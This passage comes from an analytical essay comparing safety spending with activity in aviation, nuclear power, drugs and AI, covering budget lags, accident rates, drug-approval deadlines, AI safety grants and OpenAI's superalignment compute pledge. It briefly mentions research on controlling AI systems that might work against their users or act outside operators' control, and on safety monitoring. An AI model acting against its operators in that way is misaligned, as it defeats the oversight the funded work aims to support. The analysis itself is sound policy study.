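$50 million × 0.8^5 = $16 million

of its increase left, so about two-thirds of it has gone. But total extra spending is still $116 million a year, or 78 percent of the original $150 million. Anyone who looked only at the regulator's budget would think the response had mostly faded.

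Rules can weaken too. Congress exempted the existing 737 MAX models from a crew-alerting requirement two years after passing it, and during the Seabrook dispute the NRC changed its evacuation rule so that a state couldn't block a plant by refusing to cooperate. A falling budget can also reduce safety without any change in the law, by leaving too few inspectors to enforce the rules.

Congress could make rules and budgets last for more similar periods. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* recommends that laws passed in response to a crisis expire unless Congress renews them. The FDA's prescription drug fees already work this way. They come up for renewal every five years, and Congress has renewed them each time since 1992. Drug companies want fast reviews and the FDA needs the money to pay its reviewers, so both have a strong reason to support renewal. Few budget increases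 after accidents have supporters with such a direct interest in keeping them.

### Did interest in reactor safety fade after 1981?

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention. An event causes the "alarmed discovery" of a problem, and people demand a solution. They then learn what a solution would cost, and their interest declines even if the problem remains. DeLeo and colleagues note that Birkland is more optimistic than Downs, because he thinks such events can lead to lasting changes in institutions and attitudes.

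NRC research after Three Mile Island seems to fit Downs's cycle well. Contracts peaked in 1981, two years after the accident, and were due to fall by about half by 1986. White House budget officials were also questioning the value of the research, as Downs's theory predicts once costs become clear.

However, the cuts didn't fall heavily on work that the accident had prompted, which suggests that fading interest in the accident didn't cause them. Much of the reduction came from the end of the LOFT test reactor, a project that long predated the accident, while funding to estimate accident risks grew. Sandia National Laboratories, which studied severe accidents for the NRC, still received about $24 million a year while the whole programme halved, so its share rose from about 11 percent to about a fifth. Spending on inspection also kept growing.

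The evidence fits a shift in priorities better than a loss of interest in the accident at Three Mile Island, although weaker support for research in general probably deepened the cuts. Downs's cycle may explain some of the remaining cuts, such as those to research on waste and the health effects of radiation, but those subjects had little to do with the accident.

### Cause or release?

Comparing what went wrong with what the money bought is one way to tell whether an accident caused spending or only triggered spending that had already been proposed. The requirement to test drugs before sale addressed the exact failure that killed people in 1937, and earlier bills hadn't included it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC moved its research towards small leaks and human error, which had received too little attention. In both cases, the accident clearly changed what people spent money on.

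The spending matched the accident less closely in 1962 and after the Washington collision of 2025, when much of the $12.52 billion went to replace old radar and telephone lines. Those accidents seem more to have released money for problems that officials already knew about. Even when the spending closely matches the accident, officials may have known about the problem beforehand. The money that followed Vioxx paid for monitoring drugs on sale, but the FDA had been asking for it since the early 1990s.

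Accidents can still make a large difference by releasing money, but one that brings a reform forward by six months has a much smaller effect than one that ends a deadlock. Eisenhower's aviation bill would probably have reached Congress within months without the collisions of 1958. The FDA, however, had asked for monitoring fees and received only a small, restricted amount by 2002, and without Vioxx it might have continued to receive little. The two kinds of accident may look the same in a yearly budget series.

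## Did safety suffer when spending lagged?

American airlines halved their accident rate in six years during the 1960s, while FAA funding hardly grew for most of that time. That record doesn't support the idea that delays in funding caused deaths, even when money came only after an accident and paid for a problem officials already knew about. The evidence is less reassuring for reactors, where accidents were too rare to yield a useful rate, and for drugs, where many injuries were hard to recognise.

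### Fewer airline accidents on a flat budget

Between 1962 and 1968, FAA funding rose by less than 8 percent while passenger-miles more than doubled. GAO also compiled accident rates for almost the same years. General aviation, in the last column, is mostly private and business flying.

| Year | Airline accidents | Per 100,000 hours flown | Per million miles flown | General aviation, per 100,000 hours |
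|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 77 | 1.866 | 0.063 | 31.0 |
| 1965 | 83 | 1.769 | 0.054 | 31.1 |
| 1967 | 70 | 1.193 | 0.032 | 27.6 |
| 1968 | 71 | 1.109 | 0.028 | 20.6 |
| 1969 | 63 | 0.935 | 0.023 | 18.8 |
| 1972 | 50 | 0.785 | 0.019 | 15.5 |

The airline accident rate per hour flown fell by about 11 percent a year from 1963 to 1969, but by only about 6 percent a year from 1969 to 1972, when the FAA's funding was rising steeply. The new money may still have helped, because new equipment takes years to install and, with only 50 or 60 accidents a year, chance can move the rate noticeably. But the accident rates don't show when the lag in spending began or ended.

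Jets are one likely reason. Dividing the accident rate per hour by the rate per mile gives the fleet's average speed, which rose from about 300 miles an hour in 1963 to about 410 in 1972 as airlines replaced propeller aircraft. Jet engines have fewer moving parts to fail, and jets cruise above most bad weather. Most private pilots kept flying propeller aircraft, and their accident rate fell by only 11 percent between 1963 and 1967, compared with 36 percent for the airlines. This suggests that much of the airlines' improvement came from something they bought or did. Later figures aren't comparable, because the definition of an accident for light aircraft changed in 1968.

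It could also have come from the radars and beacons that the government ordered after 1956, since airliners relied on them more than private pilots did. This is more plausible because investigators of the Grand Canyon collision, which followed the spending lag of the early 1950s, cited inadequate facilities and too few controllers. That lag probably led to deaths. The lag of the 1960s began just after a large investment, so the FAA could fall behind traffic for several years before the shortage became dangerous.

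Even then, a shortage of controllers tends to cause delays before it causes collisions, because controllers can keep aircraft on the ground. By the end of the decade, airlines already had costly delays. Airlines also had commercial reasons to spend on reliability, which made flying somewhat safer. An engine failure in flight can kill everyone aboard, but far more often it leads to a diverted flight, a repair bill and a stranded aircraft.

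Jets and the earlier investment probably explain most of the improvement, although these figures can't separate their effects. Airlines paid for safer engines in the price of the aircraft, and that money never appeared in the FAA's budget. Total safety spending may therefore have lagged much less than the FAA's ratio suggests.

### Five decades of falling risk

For passengers, the chance of dying on any one flight is a more useful measure. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated it worldwide, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

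| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying roughly halved every decade. FAA funding was much less steady, rising steeply in the early 1980s and falling in the mid-1990s. The comparison is loose because the FAA regulates only one country. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators and accident investigators all contributed, but the research was mainly meant to measure the trend, not explain it.

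Comparing countries gives a better idea of the causes. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022 the worst group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the best. Some of that gap exists because the countries were grouped by safety in the first place. Still, airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so better aircraft can't fully explain it. Airports, maintenance, training and oversight, which all cost money, probably matter a great deal.

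The figures for 2025 were worse. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board, against a five-year average of six accidents and 198 deaths. The crash of an Air India flight and the collision near Washington caused more than three-quarters of those deaths. Over longer periods, the fatal accident rate still fell, from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

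In the United States, fatal airline accidents are now so rare that the death rate is a poor measure of recent changes in safety. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, writing in GOOD's *Compared to driving, flying is extraordinarily safe*, put the risk for 2016–2024 at one passenger death per 97.7 million boardings. They counted 73 deaths over the ten years to 2025, at least 64 of them in the Washington collision. (Boeing partly funds their research centre, which operates independently.) With fewer than ten deaths in the other nine years, the underlying risk could have doubled without the death count showing it.

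This makes it hard to tell whether the ageing air traffic equipment has made flying more dangerous. In late 2026 the journalist James Fallows argued that the foundations of the American safety record may be weakening. Daleo reports in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* that the National Transportation Safety Board accused Fallows of sensationalising tragedies. The rate of runway incursions, in which something is on a runway when it shouldn't be, gives his argument little support. The FAA recorded 33 per million take-offs and landings in 2023, 30 in 2025 and 26 so far in 2026. But that rate counts minor errors along with near-collisions, and it doesn't measure the condition of the radar.

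### Too few reactor accidents to count

By March 1979 American utilities had run water-cooled reactors for roughly 450 reactor-years, with one severe accident, Three Mile Island. A single accident is very weak evidence about the underlying risk, which could, with 95 percent confidence, have been anywhere from 1 in 80 to 1 in 18,000 per reactor per year. The accident record might have been the same even if the boom had made reactors several times more dangerous or several times safer.

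Engineers therefore estimate the core-damage frequency, the yearly chance that a reactor's fuel will be badly damaged. They do so in three steps:

1. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power.
2. For each event, they estimate how likely each safety system and operator is to fail.
3. They add up the probabilities of all the combinations that end in damaged fuel.

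The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT led for the government and finished in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. If that was right, the chance of at least one such accident in 450 reactor-years was

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^450 = 0.022

or about 2 percent. Either the industry was very unlucky in 1979 or the estimate was too low.

Near misses point to the second explanation. In 1982, analysts working for the NRC at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed malfunctions reported between 1969 and 1979 and estimated how close each had come to damaging the core. They put the risk of core damage at between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor per year, at least 30 times the 1975 figure. Their result depended heavily on a few events, including the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island, and the industry's own inspection body, INPO, thought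 it was far too high. But if it was roughly right, reactors were much more dangerous during the lag than officials believed, although they did almost no harm to the public.

By the 1990s, most utilities' risk estimates for their plants were below 1 in 10,000. These estimates followed the expensive retrofits of the 1980s, which may well have reduced risk by a large amount. But analysts had also changed their methods and data, and the utilities were assessing their own plants. The estimates are therefore better for finding a plant's weakest point than for measuring how much the spending reduced risk.

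More regulators might not have prevented Three Mile Island. The AEC was mainly short of staff to review and inspect plants, but the accident followed malfunctions at other plants that nobody had recognized as a pattern. A larger staff would have helped only if some of them had read the reports from those plants.

### Spending that saved few lives

A lag in safety spending does little harm if the missing money would have bought little safety. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates of the cost of saving a year of life in the United States. The 587 measures ranged from those that saved more money than they cost to those that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

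| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save 58 years through injury prevention or 147 through medical care. A safety budget could double with little effect on deaths if the increase went to the wrong measures.

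A member of the same research team gives an example in an article for the NCPA, an American think tank. Controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $2.8 million a year and would save at most one life every ten years, or $5.4 million for each year of life saved. The stricter limits on radioactive releases that the AEC proposed in 1971 may also have offered little safety for the money, since most nuclear plants already released far less than the old limits allowed.

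The medians don't show how much the country actually spent on each type of measure, because they cover measures that analysts had chosen to study, including some that nobody had adopted. They also rely on forecasts and count only deaths, so a pollution rule that mainly prevents illness would look like very poor value. The value of protection against rare disasters is especially hard to estimate. A stronger containment building saves no one in most years, so its estimated value depends almost entirely on how likely the analyst thinks a meltdown is.

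### Did the 1962 drug law make patients safer?

Safety requirements can also do harm if they keep useful products off the market. The best-known argument of this kind concerns the 1962 amendments, which raised the cost of testing a drug. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold before) per year in 1951–1962, but only 16.1 per year in 1963–1970.

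Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the amendments by fitting a model to the years 1948–1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from recent prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–1971.

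Having fewer new drugs does patients no harm if the missing ones wouldn't have worked, so Peltzman checked whether doctors had been prescribing useless drugs before the 1962 law. If advertising had misled them, he reasoned, they would have learned from experience and stopped prescribing those drugs. But demand for new drugs barely fell over their first four years on sale. He concluded that the law had prevented little waste and had cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drugs.

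Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes the reaction at Senate hearings in 1973, where the FDA pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962. Peltzman's model allowed for this, although 15 years of data is not much for predicting the next eight. The agency also said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the choice of "important" drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change.

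The more damaging criticism was that doctors may not know which drugs work. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, argued that heavy prescribing doesn't prove that a drug is any good. Seidman notes that a doctor generally can't learn much about a drug from experience without a large controlled trial. If so, steady demand might mean only that doctors never found out which drugs were ineffective. Peltzman did check his results against expert opinion. Of the drugs that the American Medical Association had assessed, he classed 16 of the 80 from 1960–1962 as ineffective or no better than cheaper ones, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–1970. He didn't consider this fall from 20 percent to about 10 percent statistically reliable, but it is what the law's supporters would have hoped for.

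That paper leaves out drug safety. Seidman reports that Peltzman, in a longer work, tentatively concluded that the amendments had so far neither produced a significant safety benefit nor blocked an extraordinary advance. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared individual drugs in the United States and Britain. He thought the British had gained from getting new drugs sooner and had suffered little from the extra side effects.

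One of the drugs in that debate was practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States. It later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. One drug can't settle the argument, but this case shows that a comparison made after a few years can miss a serious harm.

The old system had also allowed some harm in the United States. Although the FDA never approved thalidomide, its manufacturer gave more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors as an experiment. The law allowed this with almost no supervision. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The 1962 rules on human trials addressed this gap, regardless of how the requirement to prove effectiveness affected innovation. Peltzman's figures are good evidence that the 1962 law reduced the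 number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that it left patients worse off.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A regulator can also have less time for its work even when its funding grows. The user fees that began in 1992 paid for more drug reviewers but came with deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. They counted a drug as having a problem if it received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, or left the market.

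KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the FDA found mistakes in the data and that Carpenter published corrected results.

| Approved 1993–2005 | Number of drugs | Problems, first version | Problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| At other times | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The corrected percentages imply about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, and including them raised the rate in the second group by about two percentage points. The threefold difference remained after the correction, but it is based on about two dozen drugs.

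Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, rejected the idea that deadlines affect safety. In KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, she says the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" and calls the deadlines "guidelines". An FDA spokesman added that a senior official had told managers that year that they could miss a deadline if necessary. The dispute went on for years. Carpenter published a follow-up with other colleagues in 2012, and Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged it in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also replied to the first study.

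Rushed reviewers may have missed warning signs. Alternatively, drugs with doubtful safety may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, in which case they would have caused problems however quickly they were reviewed. If haste was to blame, the FDA needed more time or more reviewers for each drug, whereas closer monitoring after approval would have done more good if the drugs themselves were riskier.

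### When an industry can learn from its failures

Aviation could tolerate a lag in safety spending partly because it had so many accidents to learn from. In 1963 American airlines had about three accidents every two weeks. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how manufacturers added an alarm when pilots forgot to lower the landing gear. Investigators could usually find the wreckage and learn from it, and passengers kept flying, so the industry survived to apply the lessons. This was still a terrible way to learn. Higgins puts the number of deaths in civil aviation since it began at about 185,000.

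Drugs probably injure far more people than aircraft do, but drug failures are much harder to see. Doctors could learn almost nothing from each heart attack caused by Vioxx until someone compared thousands of patients. Reactor accidents are obvious, but there were too few to learn from, and after Three Mile Island regulators stopped licensing new plants across the country. A lag in safety spending was therefore more dangerous for drugs and reactors than for airlines in the 1960s, because mistakes could accumulate for years before anyone corrected them.

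Even in aviation, an accident helps other airlines only if someone investigates it and publishes the result. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The figure was 78 percent in North America and 19 percent in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025. But investigation alone isn't enough. Russia and its neighbours completed the highest share of reports, 81 percent, but their accident rate was about twice the world average.

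As crashes became rarer, airlines needed another way to learn about risks. In 1997 American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for hazards before they caused accidents. Airlines share safety data with each other, staff can report mistakes anonymously without punishment, and analysts study recordings from ordinary flights for signs of danger, such as aircraft approaching a runway too fast. Adrian Young, who reviews accidents for the Dutch consultancy To70, says in Calder's *How safe was air travel in 2025?* that the very low number of accidents makes this work increasingly important.

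This approach depends on near misses that people can recognise. When two aircraft almost collide on a runway, the danger is obvious and their crews can describe what went wrong, but a patient who takes a harmful drug and happens to stay well has nothing to report.

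## Has AI safety spending kept pace with AI so far?

Foundations expected to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, while four of the largest American technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by about 77 percent. By that comparison, safety spending is more than keeping pace. Compared with revenue, however, it is falling behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. AI companies publish little about their own safety spending, which may be as large as the foundations' grants.

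### Which spending counts

The four kinds of safety spending exist in AI too, but in different proportions. The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA, so spending by regulators, the best-documented kind in other industries, is very small in AI. Compliance costs are no easier to find in AI companies' accounts than they were in other industries when GAO asked for them. Most of the visible money comes from philanthropic foundations, which fund research and researcher training. Much of the rest is voluntary spending inside AI companies.

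The word "safety" also covers very different work. A company might use it for removing abusive images, reducing wrong answers, or checking whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or act outside its operators' control. Only the last concerns severe risks, and it is the closest equivalent to preventing a nuclear meltdown. A company that counted content moderators and quality testers could report a far larger safety budget without doing more about severe risks.

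Most of the foundation grants are for severe risks, but these aren't always separated from other harms. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes AI's effects on young people in the same programme as biological and cyber threats.

### Grants roughly tripled in a year

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

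Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiles figures for the other funders from public lists, job advertisements and private communications. The table includes the funders with an entry for both years.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Difficulty with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Some grants cover several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | An estimate; no list of grants by November 2026 |
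| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | The 2026 figure was a target, on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Includes some grants for other causes |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $128m | Several are rough estimates |
| Total | $566m | $1,742m | Some money appears twice |

Two more funders expected to give about $110 million between them in 2026, but the bulletin has no 2025 figure for either.

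Even for 2025, the two sources give different figures for Coefficient Giving. Manifund's $409 million is the sum of two public lists of grants, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general, while the funder's own $351 million covers a narrower set of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total poses a similar problem on a smaller scale, since some of it went to causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned 89 organisations that the fund had recommended for money to one or two causes each, based on their websites. It puts AI's share at 86 percent, or all but about $5 million of the total.

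A commitment can also take years to spend. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Safety work will therefore grow more smoothly than commitments, just as the FAA paid for its air traffic overhaul long after Congress voted the money.

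The growth depends on very few donors. Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the table's total in 2025 and was due to supply 57 percent in 2026. Moskovitz also gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been giving to AI safety for a long time. AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from new donors.

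Coefficient Giving attributes its increased giving mostly to expectations about AI's future. It says many experts now expect AI to transform society sooner than they used to, possibly within a few years. But it also cites the "unprecedented revenue growth" of AI companies, so the industry's growth helped persuade it to give more. The OpenAI Foundation is tied more directly to that growth, because its wealth rises with OpenAI's value. Its grants could therefore grow by default, although it also funds medical research and can decide each year how much goes to safety.

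### How the answer changes with the activity measure

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, the Financial Times put their plans for the year at about $725 billion. With capital spending as the activity measure, the safety ratio for the funders in the table was

2025: $566 million / $410 billion = $1.38 per $1,000

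2026: $1,742 million / $725 billion = $2.40 per $1,000

Company accounts provide two other measures of activity, revenue and spending on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives the company's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* gives separately reported revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. It also puts computing and infrastructure spending at $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier.

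| Safety spending | Activity measure | Period | Change in safety ratio | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (own figures) | Capital spending, four companies | 2025–26 | +61% | 2.4 |
| All funders in the first table | Capital spending, four companies | 2025–26 | +74% | 2.7 |
| Coefficient Giving | Anthropic's revenue | 2024–25 | −82% | 0.10 |
| Coefficient Giving | Anthropic's revenue | 2025–26 | −61% | 0.30 |
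| All funders | Anthropic's revenue | 2025–26 | −57% | 0.33 |
| Coefficient Giving | Anthropic's computing costs | 2025–26 | −27% | 0.64 |
| All funders | Anthropic's computing costs | 2025–26 | −21% | 0.72 |

These comparisons are rough. The 2026 revenue covers only nine months, so the full-year ratio will have fallen further, and the computing costs cover only the first half of each year. They are also sensitive to small changes in what counts as safety spending. Using Manifund's $409 million as the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving reduces the first row's increase from 61 to 38 percent. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants are the least certain, reduces the second row's increase from 74 to 49 percent.

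Measuring AI's growth by revenue overstates how far safety spending has fallen behind. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million in 2023, and a young company finding its first customers grows much faster than the industry as a whole.

Capital spending, by contrast, understates growth at the companies whose models are most likely to pose severe risks, because much of it has little to do with the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic were also increasing their computing power faster than the world overall.

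Computing costs are probably the best of the three measures, although they come from a single company and include the cost of serving customers. They suggest that grants fell somewhat behind in 2026 despite tripling.

Anthropic's future computing costs are also more certain than future grants. IBTimes UK reports that the company has fixed or minimum commitments of at least $265.6 billion for cloud services, computing and infrastructure up to June 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $66 billion a year, or 3.7 times its spending rate in the first half of 2026. Grants would have to nearly quadruple again to keep up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

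The single ratio people often cite to compare spending on AI with spending on safety means little unless they say which figures it uses. For 2025, the figures above could give a ratio of 1,168 to 1 (capital spending to Coefficient Giving's own total), 724 to 1 (capital spending to all the funders' total) or 13 to 1 (Anthropic's revenue to Coefficient Giving's total). None of these ratios includes what AI companies themselves spend on safety.

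### Public testing bodies

Governments started with modest sums. In April 2023 Britain announced an initial £100 million for the task force that later became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is about 1 percent of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requested for 2026. The European Commission planned in 2024 to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office, but their work also includes promoting the use of AI and enforcing rules that have little to do with severe risks.

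These figures cover only the start of each body, so they can't show whether public spending has kept pace. The British sum was a one-off announcement, the American sum was a ceiling for a single year, and the European figure was a hiring plan for an office with several responsibilities. Measuring a trend would require knowing how much each body spends on testing models each year.

Public and private money also overlap. The British institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, according to Manifund, but nobody has published how much each gave. Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders in the first table, is also a backer, so adding the whole fund to the foundations' grants would count some money twice.

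In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. That averages $50 million a year, in donated computing time rather than cash. These contributions resemble user fees in some ways, but no law requires the companies to continue them.

### Staff and papers

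*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates how many people work full-time on AI safety by listing organisations and estimating the staff of each.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other work, such as policy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The results depend heavily on which organisations are counted. One commenter on the original post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, argued that about 55 people did non-technical research in 2022, not 100. The commenter said that some of the listed institutes weren't focused on AI safety and that others employed no full-time researchers on it. If the 2022 figure is changed to 55, the total roughly triples by 2025. But the 2025 list may include similar organisations, and cutting its non-technical figure by the same proportion lowers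 the growth to about 2.5 times. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* is therefore probably right that staff numbers grew by between two and a half and three times, even if its totals are wrong.

The computing power used to train leading models grew far more than safety staff did. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If that rate held from 2022 to 2025, training compute rose at least 64-fold while safety staff rose 2.75-fold, an elasticity of about 0.03. This comparison is harsh, because a model that takes ten times as much computing power to train doesn't need ten times as many people to test it. It is still a useful warning, because larger models can do more and each new ability may need its own tests.

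Counts of research papers cover more of the field. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which used software to sort the articles, estimated that about 2 percent of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. This is a share of articles, though people sometimes quote it as safety's share of all AI spending. Companies leave much of their most expensive work unpublished, so safety's share of spending could be quite different.

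Staff counts inside companies are even less reliable. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and gave senior staff in other teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A count by team name would fall to zero, although some of the work continued elsewhere. Transfers can also raise counts suddenly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects in November 2026. That is almost a tenth of the 2025 estimate for the whole field, but many of these employees will work on keeping hackers out, which the estimate may not count as AI safety.

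### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control future AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This is probably the best-known safety spending pledge by an AI company.

The wording of OpenAI's promise was ambiguous. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little until the fourth year. On any reading, the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

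That matters a great deal for a company growing this quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled the total every year. The promised 20 units, spread evenly over four years, would give the team five units a year. Its share would be 5 percent in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and 0.2 percent in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept its promise while the safety ratio fell by 96 percent.

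In practice the team seems to have received far less than even this. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that its share never came close to 20 percent of the 2023 total. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly computing budget reviews, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team published one notable experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

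OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024) reported that by August several more safety researchers had left the company, including co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources were anonymous and disagreed about the cause of the computing shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start. Leike's public statement supports the main claim, but nobody outside the company has seen the budgets.

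daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* has since given a more exact figure, citing a New Yorker investigation. It says the team received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, which is consistent with Kahn's account. But the article is only a short summary of the New Yorker's reporting, and it doesn't explain whether the percentage refers to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or to a later, larger total.

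### Shares of computing power in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research AI systems do, and how well people oversee those systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimates for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6 percent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, while research done by AI systems used about 12 percent.

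The figure covers one week, so it gives no trend, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. The 6 percent is also a share of research computing only. If half of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for research, which is purely an assumption, safety's share would have been

0.06 × 0.5 × $8.9 billion = $267 million

in six months, without counting salaries. Over a full year that would come to about $530 million, nearly as much as all the funders in the first table gave in 2025. The assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the calculation suggests that the grants may be less than half of all the money spent on AI safety. If Anthropic keeps safety at 6 percent, this spending will also grow automatically with its research computing, which grants don't do.

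OpenAI says the safety monitoring it introduced in August has a compute overhead of about 20 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's 2023 promise, which was for research into controlling future systems rather than monitoring current ones. The overhead presumably applies only to the work being monitored, so monitoring a quarter of OpenAI's computing, for example, would add 5 percent to the total.

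Unlike a fixed promise, monitoring has the advantage that spending on it should grow by default. Its cost rises with the amount of work being monitored, as with aircraft inspections. But OpenAI can switch it off or find a cheaper method, and outsiders couldn't tell from spending alone whether a cheaper method worked as well.

### Does money understate the effort?

Some work makes AI both safer and more useful, and no safety budget includes all of it. For example, companies commonly train chatbots by having people rate answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop this method, which also made chatbots much easier to sell. If half the cost of this training counted as safety spending, the safety ratio would look far higher, and it would rise as the industry grew because companies need the method for every new product.

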